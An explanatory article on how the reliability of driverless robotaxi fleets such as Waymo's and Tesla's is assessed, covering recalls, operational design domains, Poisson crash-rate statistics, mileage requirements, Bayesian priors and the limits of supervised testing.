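# Testing Driverless Vehicle Fleets: How Reliability Is Assessed When No Human Supervises

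## What a driverless fleet is and what has to be shown about it

A driverless fleet is a group of road vehicles that one company operates with no human driver inside them. Each vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions: sensing the road, choosing a path, steering, braking, and handling whatever goes wrong. The best-known fleets are robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app. Before the driver is removed, the company, regulators, and the people who share the road all need good reason to believe that the vehicles will very rarely hurt anyone. This is hard to establish, mainly because serious crashes are already rare when humans drive.

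### Level 4 and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, describes the upper levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, which includes Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at every moment. A Level 3 system can drive unwatched in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked. A Level 4 system does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no supervision. A Level 5 system would do the same under all conditions, but no such vehicle exists.

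Today's driverless fleets are therefore Level 4 fleets. The level specifies only who is responsible for which part of the driving, not how well the system drives. A Level 4 system that drives badly is still Level 4, and so is a prototype with a test driver in the front seat.

The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the developer means the system to drive. The most visible limit is the service area, though permits and business plans shape that too. In Los Angeles, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, covered 210 square miles until it added three neighbourhoods on 3 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Riders still could not call a car to the city's main airport.

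An ODD can shrink as well as grow. Through the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that they later began to, stopped for more than two months in mid-2026, and resumed at the end of July. During that pause, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might drive them into a closed freeway construction zone, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that California barred the cars from its freeways in November after several had entered active construction zones, and that Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide.

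A claim about safety thus holds for one ODD at one date. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers over 2021–2024, but excluded freeways because Waymo did not drive on them without a human. The result favoured Waymo, but it cannot be applied to the freeway trouble of 2026.

### Supervised, driverless and remotely driven vehicles

Companies and reporters use the word "autonomous" for different arrangements. In a supervised vehicle, a safety driver sits on board, in any seat, and steps in when the system errs. In driverless operation, the vehicle has no human driver inside. It may still have remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises it, for instance on how to get around an obstruction, while the vehicle controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person elsewhere steers and sets the speed, so the vehicle still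 has a human driver.

Tesla uses more than one of these. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver because the rules there require one, and Tesla leaves them out of its driverless count, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). In its Texas and Florida cities, the cars run without an employee on board, but a remote operator may assist a car or take control of it. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla includes collisions during either kind of intervention in its published record. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash database has a single category for remote assistance and remote driving, so a researcher cannot tell from it whether software or a remote human had control at the moment of impact.

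### What changes when the safety driver leaves

A safety driver catches the system's mistakes, including those the system has not detected, and then puts the car somewhere safe. Without a safety driver, the ADS has to do both. If the vehicle cannot go on because a sensor has failed, the road is blocked, or the car has reached the edge of its ODD, the ADS should bring it to a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat is the fallback, but a Level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

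Detecting trouble can be harder than responding to it. Waymo told the regulator that on 20 April 2026 one of its unoccupied vehicles came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to NHTSA's summary (2026), the software might let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) connects the recall with a car that floodwater washed off a road in San Antonio. Slowing down suggests that the system had responded to something unusual, but it did not treat the water as a reason to stop.

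A crash on 8 May was different because the system seems to have detected no problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic, then rolled forward into another vehicle after cross-traffic briefly hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. Most human drivers would have remembered that the officer had stopped them.

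Stopping is not always simple either. A car that stops in a live lane obstructs the traffic behind it, but after a collision it may be right for the car to stay exactly where it is. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues judge that the dragging probably added to the pedestrian's injuries, and they count the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down Level 4 programmes.

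Passengers cannot replace the missing driver. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and driverless vehicles often carry no passengers. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only", but Hubbard, using California Public Utilities Commission data, found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

### Three meanings of reliability

Calling a fleet reliable can mean that it seldom crashes, that it seldom gets stuck, or that all its vehicles can be trusted at once even though they run the same software. A fleet can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

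The California data show that stoppages are far more common than crashes. In that same quarter, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state and reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however slight. Over the same miles, its remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles and roughly 800 times for each collision. Many of these stops must have been short and harmless, and a car that stops to get advice may be working as designed. But a stopped car can block a street or an ambulance, and a developer can lower its crash rate by making its cars stop more readily, a tradeoff that crash figures alone don't reveal.

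Dependability across a fleet is a separate problem because the cars share software. Human drivers make somewhat different mistakes from one another, but cars running the same program are liable to make the same mistake wherever the same circumstances arise. A single fault or event may also disable many of them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and officers' hand signals, each appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

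Shared software also lets a company correct every car within days, if the correction works. After Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, the company sent new software to all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour at the time but no collisions, so the problem might not appear in a crash rate. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the fix, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports.

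### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo publishes the longest driverless record. It opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, two-thirds of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Earlier in 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. Its recalls give a rough measure of the fleet's growth. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles, though only those that had run software from before November 2024, and the November 2026 recall covers 4,488. The company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which relies on a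 Semafor report with unnamed sources.

Tesla started later than Waymo and has added cars faster. It had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of autonomous vehicles in May 2026 and 1,507 on 17 November, when Waymo had 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), the source of the November counts, warns that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Tesla's mileage is much smaller than Waymo's. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, Tesla recorded 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board, about two-thirds of them in Austin. On 2 December it claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. Less than six weeks earlier, the running counter on Tesla's safety page had stood at 3.6 million. Until Tesla clarifies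 what the total includes, the smaller figure is the one to use, because a human may have prevented crashes on supervised miles.

Among other operators, Amazon's Zoox and Motional are working on robotaxis in American cities, Baidu runs a robotaxi service in China, and Aurora develops self-driving trucks for freight routes in Texas. American companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but do not have to report miles. In July 2026 IIHS noted that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so it was impossible to tell how often the other companies' vehicles crashed. Tesla took a first step toward disclosing its mileage with a report in October.

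### How rare the failures are

A crash count means little without the exposure, the amount of driving over which the crashes occurred. Teoh and colleagues calculated crash rates for human drivers from police records and official mileage in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways. Over about 222 billion miles, they counted some 900,000 crash involvements (a crash between two cars counts as two), of which 4,895 were fatal. The rates were 4.06 involvements per million miles and 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles.

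The table shows roughly how many events human drivers would have had over the two fleets' driverless miles, calculated by multiplying these rates by those miles.

| Crash involvement | Human miles per event | Expected in Tesla's 3.1 million miles | Expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that police recorded | 250,000 | 13 | 1,100 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 670,000 | 5 | 400 |
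| Fatal | 45 million | 0.07 | 6 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of Tesla's miles were driven in Austin, but only about 4% of the human miles behind these rates were. Tesla itself estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over its 3.1 million miles, about twice the figure here. Waymo's injury benchmark is also more than double that of Teoh and colleagues, partly because it accounts for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The choice of human benchmark can therefore change a result substantially.

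A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about an even chance of covering 3.1 million miles without a fatal crash, so a clean record at that distance is almost no evidence about deaths. A small operator would wait a long time for better evidence. If it ran 100 cars for 50,000 miles each per year, and they were only as safe as the average human driver, it could expect one fatal crash in nine years. A safer system would need an even longer wait, and the developer will keep changing the software in the meantime.

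Assessors also have to decide what standard the fleet should beat. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate to be 68% below the human average, but they decline to conclude that a lower rate makes a deployment "safe", because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard.

Developers and regulators therefore use several kinds of evidence besides the count of driverless miles. They send out vehicles with safety drivers and log each disengagement, a switch from automated to human control. They test the system on tracks and in simulation with concrete scenarios, which are traffic situations with every parameter fixed. They may compare its responses with those of a reference driver model, a computer model of an attentive and competent human. They also use simulation to search for rare failures, and they check the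 remote support the vehicles rely on. After release, they study crash records, which in the United States come mostly from NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which requires companies to report crashes involving driving automation. A developer may then combine this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check and refers readers to its safety case for how it judges whether the system is ready.

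## How many miles it takes to show a low crash rate

The simplest evidence about a driverless fleet is a count of its crashes over a known distance. How useful that count is depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If they would have had fewer than about three, even a record of no crashes is weak evidence that the fleet crashes less often than they do.

### What a clean record can prove

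Suppose a fleet crashes at a true average rate of λ per mile and drives m miles. The expected number of crashes is λm, but the actual number varies by chance. If crashes happen independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly k crashes is then e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!, which reduces to e^(−λm) when k = 0. The probability of no crashes is therefore 37% when the expected number is one and 5% when it is three.

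Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of being misled by chance. Setting e^(−λm) equal to 0.05 gives λm ≈ 3, so after m miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/m. A fleet with a true rate above that limit would have less than a 5% chance of driving m miles without an event. To claim a 95% probability that the rate lies below the limit, an assessor would also have to say how likely each possible rate seemed before the first mile.

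*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to deaths. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The report treats each mile as a trial with probability R of passing without a death, here 99.9999989%, so n miles without a death give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n. At 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05)/ln(R), or 275 million miles. The Poisson formula gives the same answer, since 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, according to the report.

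A death during the test doesn't make the method useless, but it raises the limit and lengthens the drive.

| Deaths seen in m miles | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/m | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/m | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/m | 578 million |
| 10 | 17.0/m | 1.56 billion |

The required distance also depends on which human rate the fleet has to match. Kalra and Paddock count people killed on all American roads. Teoh and colleagues found 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on urban roads, and 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

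The 275 million miles are a minimum, and a fleet could easily fail the test without being dangerous. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet 20% safer would have a 9% chance. To have an 80% chance, a fleet would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers. Passing is hard partly because other people cause many of the crashes, and no software can prevent all of those. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

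### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

Since real fleets will have some deaths, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate reasonably precisely. The random variation in a Poisson count is roughly the square root of the count, so the relative error shrinks slowly as deaths accumulate. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which a fleet with the human death rate would reach after 8.8 billion miles.

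Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers is harder still when the improvement is modest. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. That gap of 11 is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance, because a count near 43 commonly varies by six or seven in either direction. Even then, the test would detect a real improvement of that size only half the time, which is called a power of 50%. Researchers usually want 80%, which would take 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement and 215 billion for a 5% improvement. Kalra and Paddock give both the 5 billion and 11 billion figures, so anyone quoting them should say which power is meant.

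Their results for injuries and ordinary crashes are much less forbidding, as the table shows.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show by a clean record that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove a 20% improvement with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

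The figure of billions of miles follows from the small improvement that Kalra and Paddock chose as their example, though people often cite it as if it applied to any fleet. By an exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 580 million miles to show that it is safer, and it would pass with two deaths or fewer. Kalra and Paddock note that answering a weaker question may take fewer miles. For example, a regulator might ask only whether a fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers, while expecting it to be better.

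Their time estimates are now more outdated than their mileage calculations. They assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time, Google's whole test fleet had 55 cars. The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) cites an analyst who put Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June, so the fleet was covering roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

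These distances also assume that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock warn that it is uncertain because one year's deaths are only a sample, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the rate changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). The sampling error matters little. In Waymo's example, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the confidence interval barely changed once the human data covered more than 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the fleet's small crash count. More driving does not reduce the errors caused by underreporting or by comparing fleets and humans on different roads.

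### Waymo's miles and the question of deaths

Waymo has now driven almost enough miles to support a statement about deaths. At the rate of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have a 0.3% chance of no fatal crashes and a 1.8% chance of one or none, so either result would be significantly better than the human rate at the usual 5% level. Two fatal crashes would fall just short of significance, because the chance of two or fewer would be 6.3%.

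Waymo's public safety data do not include a count of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none for any Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, but Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles by then, and human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. For the period to June 2026, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. It reports 55 fewer such crashes than the human benchmark, a 94.8% reduction, which implies three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The number of fatal crashes is therefore between zero and three, though it could be higher if Waymo has failed to obtain a police report for some crash, because it then marks the severity as unknown. Only some of these counts would be low enough to show a low fatal crash rate.

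Three events give a wide interval, but they are enough to show that the crash rate in the combined category is far below the benchmark. The exact 95% Poisson interval is 0.6 to 8.8 events, or 1% to 15% of the 58 expected.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference. This is reasonable, because even if its true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the human rate, it would have had only about a 66% chance of getting a significant result by June. The chance would rise to 87% at about 286 million miles, where the result could still be significant with two fatal crashes. A slightly lower human benchmark would increase the miles needed. If the benchmark were 1.7 fatal involvements per 100 million miles instead of 2.2, a single fatal crash would have ruled out a significant result at the June mileage.

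Waymo also says it will test each outcome only after a power analysis done beforehand indicates that it has enough miles. A company that instead checked its record every month and published as soon as the result was favourable would have much more than a 5% chance of announcing a false success.

### Tesla's record without injuries

Tesla's short driverless record illustrates how the meaning of "zero" incidents changes as miles accumulate. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reported the company's July 2026 claim, which covered miles driven without a safety monitor in the car. Customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in all, according to The Standard, but most of those miles were driven with a monitor on board. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla announced one million unsupervised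 miles on 3 September. The company's October safety report gave 3.11 million miles to 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) gives a lower figure of almost two million from the quarterly results of 21 October, without a cut-off date. Because mileage was growing so fast, a cut-off a few weeks earlier could account for the difference.

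Most of Tesla's driverless miles were in Austin. Waymo has calculated benchmarks for human drivers there of 3.25 crashes with any injury, and 0.17 with a serious injury or death, per million miles. The table applies these rates to Tesla's distances.

| Driverless miles | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none | Serious or fatal crashes expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
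| 380,000 (July) | 1.2 | 29% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1 million (September) | 3.3 | 4% | 0.17 | 84% |
| 3.11 million (October) | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.53 | 59% |

Human drivers would have had a 29% chance of covering the July distance without an injury crash, so Tesla's clean record was unremarkable at that point. By October the record was real evidence that the cars injure people less often than the benchmark driver, and the 95% upper limit on their rate had fallen to 0.96 injury crashes per million miles, or 30% of the benchmark. The same record provides almost no evidence about serious injuries. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without a serious injury to show a rate below 0.17 per million miles. The 10 million "autonomous" miles it claimed in December would not be enough, even if all of them were driverless.

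Tesla's estimates lead to similar conclusions. According to TecnoAndroid, Tesla calculated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with a deployed airbag, and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist. The chance that a fleet that drove as well as humans would have had no airbag crashes is under 2%. The chance that it would have hit no pedestrians or cyclists is more than 50%, so the zero in that category is almost no evidence that Tesla's fleet is safer than human drivers, although it is reported alongside the other two results.

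Interpreting Tesla's zeros requires knowing what the company counted. Tesla did not define "notable" in July, and its head of AI acknowledged reported incidents, which he said involved others hitting stationary Teslas. The October zeros cover only injuries, airbags, pedestrians and cyclists, and the factor of seven in the October report refers to Full Self-Driving, the human-supervised system in Tesla's consumer cars. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, nevertheless summarised that report in its headline as five million kilometres without a single accident and a system seven times safer than a human. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written partly with AI, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in the federal data, some of them with a safety monitor aboard.

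The Austin benchmark may also be too high for Tesla. Waymo weighted it towards the parts of the city where its own cars drive, and Tesla's cars drive elsewhere and at other times. The Standard reported in July that Tesla's service in cities such as Houston and Miami was limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. According to Teslarati, the paid service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September, which excludes the late-night hours when human crash rates are generally higher. AutoGuide says the service is restricted to low-speed streets and gives a median speed before impact of 1 mph, though that figure reflects other vehicles hitting stopped Teslas as much as how Teslas drive.

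The injury result would remain statistically significant unless human drivers on Tesla's routes had fewer than 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. At 1.49, the average that Teoh and colleagues found for four urban areas, human drivers would have only about a 1% chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury crash. But the result applies only to the kind of driving that Tesla has done. TecnoAndroid reports that 113,000 of the miles were in rain, and human drivers at the Austin rate would have about a 69% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla has so far shown little about how its cars perform in rain or on the faster roads it plans to add.

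### What the Poisson model takes for granted

All these calculations assume that crashes are independent. That is nearly true of human drivers, but cars that share software can have common-cause failures. A faulty map update, for instance, might affect cars across a whole city on the same morning. If each such trigger caused three crashes on average, the upper limit of 3/m from a crash-free record would apply to the rate of triggers, and the upper limit on the crash rate would be 9/m. A crash-free record can't be used to estimate how many crashes each trigger would cause.

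Even when a fleet mixes quiet suburbs with busy junctions, the crash count follows a Poisson distribution as long as crashes are independent. The limit then applies to the average crash rate over the miles driven, which may not hold for a different mix of driving conditions. Waymo notes that neither its own data nor its human benchmarks contain appreciable snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about how often its vehicles would crash in a Minneapolis winter.

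The third assumption, that the vehicle stays the same, is false for every fleet on the road. Developers change the software all the time, often because they have found a fault. Strictly, each release is a new system with no driving record. At Waymo's pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, a release that ran for three months without a fatal crash would have an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. To bring that limit down to the human rate, the release would have to run unchanged for about eight months without a fatal crash.

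### What pooled miles hide

Companies avoid this by pooling miles across releases. Waymo does so in most of its safety research and reasonably argues that dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each portion to learn anything. It adds that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Recent miles also make up most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. The pooled figure measures the whole deployment's effect on crash rates, but not how safe the current release is.

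The yearly rates from Teoh and colleagues show how much variation a pooled rate can hide. Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million driverless miles over 2021–2024, but the rate was 0.66 in 2023 and 0.20 in 2024. These rates imply about six crashes in 9 million miles in 2023 and eight in 40 million in 2024. The drop might reflect better software, a different mix of cities, or partly luck, and there were too few crashes to separate these explanations. The zero rate for 2022 is even less informative because Waymo drove so little that year.

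Pooling miles across software releases can hide a deterioration as easily as an improvement. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, Waymo's current figure, and then installs a release that doubles the rate. After another 10 million miles, the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70. Counted separately, the new miles would show about 13 injury crashes instead of the expected seven, which is unlikely enough to raise an alarm. A large fleet that keeps separate counts can therefore detect a rise in injury crashes within a few weeks of a bad release. It can't detect a rise in serious-injury crashes that quickly, because at Waymo's rate of about one per 90 million miles, a doubling would add about a tenth of a crash over those 10 million miles.

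Tesla's record has the opposite problem because it covers such a short period. About two-thirds of the 3.11 million miles came after 3 September, so the clean record mostly reflects about six weeks of autumn driving with whatever software the cars had then. Teslarati describes the next major version, v15, as having a new architecture and about ten times as many parameters. Deciding how much of the earlier record applies to v15 takes engineering judgement, because the mileage alone cannot show it.

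### The case that testing alone cannot be enough

Computer scientists faced this problem long before robotaxis existed, because aircraft had begun to depend on software. A common target for a flight-critical system is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/m rule, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine.

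In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an assessor may believe after a long test without failures. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s), or one half when s equals t. With Tesla's figures, 3.11 million miles without an injury would give even odds of another 3.11 million, and a 95% chance only over the next 160,000 or so. A clean test therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the test itself. To claim more, an assessor needs a strong prior belief based on other evidence, and for the aviation target that belief would have to be almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources for it, including good development practice,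 redundant design and experience with similar products, and concluded that none could support such extreme claims.

Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that combining separately written programs does not remove the need for long tests. In one such scheme, three teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote, so two versions must fail at once for the vote to fail. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a joint failure can be found by multiplying their individual failure rates, and moderately reliable versions are enough. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and showing that joint failures are as rare as the multiplication implies would take as long as the test the scheme was meant to avoid.

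Road vehicles face a milder version of the problem. At an average of 25 mph, the human rate of 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles corresponds to about 550 per billion hours, so matching human drivers is hundreds of times less demanding than meeting the aviation target. A large fleet may therefore be able to drive the required distance, but only after release, when the public is exposed to whatever risk the vehicles pose. Before the first driverless trip, the 1993 argument applies to cars almost unchanged.

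### What a prior belief adds, and what it costs

However, a developer usually has some evidence of safety before road testing, because it has designed the vehicle with safety in mind, tested the parts and run the software through simulations. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the road record. But the usual mathematical forms of a prior specify much more than the assessor knows. A smooth curve chosen for convenience assigns a probability to every rate, including extremely low ones for which nobody has evidence, and those unsupported probabilities can strongly affect the result.

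Zhao, Strigini and colleagues proposed a more cautious procedure, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and again in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor states only what they can defend, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the road test, that the failure rate is no higher than the required rate p.

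When the test has been clean, the worst case puts probability θ on a crash rate of exactly ε, the highest rate the belief allows, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. Among fleets that fail the requirement, one with that rate is the most likely to have a clean record. After n clean miles, the odds that the fleet meets the requirement are θ/(1 − θ) multiplied by e^((p − ε)n).

In this example, p is Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal ε is one-tenth of that rate. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the fleet meets the goal needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The conventional calculation requires 275 million. An assessor who starts 50% sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts 10% sure needs 524 million. An assessor who starts 95% sure needs no road test,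 so the conclusion rests entirely on prior belief, which is another form of Littlewood and Strigini's objection.

The saving in miles depends on an accurate prior. If the engineering evidence justified 50% confidence but the assessor claimed 90%, then 76 million clean miles would support a confidence of about 68%, not 95%. If it justified only 10%, the figure would be 19%. The assessor could not detect the mistake from the clean record. This is a serious weakness for driving software that relies on machine learning because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, many established ways of gaining confidence in conventional software do not work on it. The people best placed to set θ are usually the developer's own engineers, who also have reasons to want a high number.

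In the example with 90% prior confidence, a single death during the test would raise the required distance from 76 million miles to at least 311 million, because a fleet ten times safer than human drivers is much less likely to cause a death than one that only just fails the requirement. After a death, the assessor also has to state how safe the fleet could be at best. If the prior allows for a perfect fleet, the worst case puts θ at perfection, and since a perfect fleet cannot kill anyone, one death reduces the confidence to zero.

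## What test drives with a human on board can and cannot show

Most developers run their software on public roads for months or years with a safety driver aboard before they send out an empty car. These supervised miles are an obvious source of the prior evidence an assessor needs before the first driverless trip, because they are plentiful and driven in real traffic. But their crash record reflects the combined performance of the software and the safety driver.

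### How supervised road testing works

The California Department of Motor Vehicles defines a test driver as a licensed person in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the vehicle and its automated driving system, and can take over immediately. Companies decide most other details of the testing, including the routes, the driver training and the rules for taking over.

Uber's former test programme in Tempe, Arizona, is unusually well documented because one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes a base with 40 Volvo SUVs and 254 operators. The cars drove set routes that Uber had already mapped. Operators trained for at least three weeks, first in a classroom, then on a closed course where motorised dummies played pedestrians,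 and finally on public roads with a mentor. While the car drove itself, they had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. At first, a second person sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop.

The logs then go to engineers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains that Waymo examines each disengagement for possible collisions and near misses. If the software could have done better, engineers use the recording to develop a fix and add the event to a library of situations for testing later versions. Supervised driving is very useful for finding faults, but it is much harder to use it to measure how safe the car would be unsupervised.

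### What the safety driver hides

Suppose that once every 10,000 miles the ADS makes an error that would cause a crash, and the safety driver catches 99% of these errors. The car then crashes once in a million miles. The human drivers that Teoh and colleagues studied had a police-recorded crash about every 250,000 miles, so the supervised car looks four times as safe. Without the safety driver, it would crash every 10,000 miles, 100 times as often as with one and 25 times as often as the human drivers.

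If the ADS makes e dangerous errors per mile and the human catches a share c of them, the supervised crash rate is e(1 − c). Removing the human multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − c). If a supervised fleet crashes once per million miles, the software alone would crash once every 100,000 miles if the human had been catching 90% of its errors, or once every 1,000 miles if the human had been catching 99.9%. More supervised driving would give a more precise estimate of the supervised crash rate, but it could not separate e from c.

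This model leaves out two kinds of crash. Some are crashes that a safety driver can't prevent, such as a car running into the back of a stationary test vehicle, and these should continue at much the same rate when the driver is removed. Others are caused by safety drivers themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mentions an Uber operator who took control to avoid a head-on collision and hit something else. It was one of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash.

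Each error that a safety driver catches ends in a takeover, which can be counted. But the number of takeovers may differ from the number of failures a driverless car would have had.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

California made this count public by requiring companies, from 2014, to report each year how often safety drivers had taken control because of a technical failure or another safety concern. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) lists the vehicle, date, place and cause of each disengagement, and the monthly mileage of each car, as the contents of these reports. Waymo and Cruise both had around 100 disengagements per million miles between December 2017 and November 2019. The lowest rate for any company in 2019 was 76 per million miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

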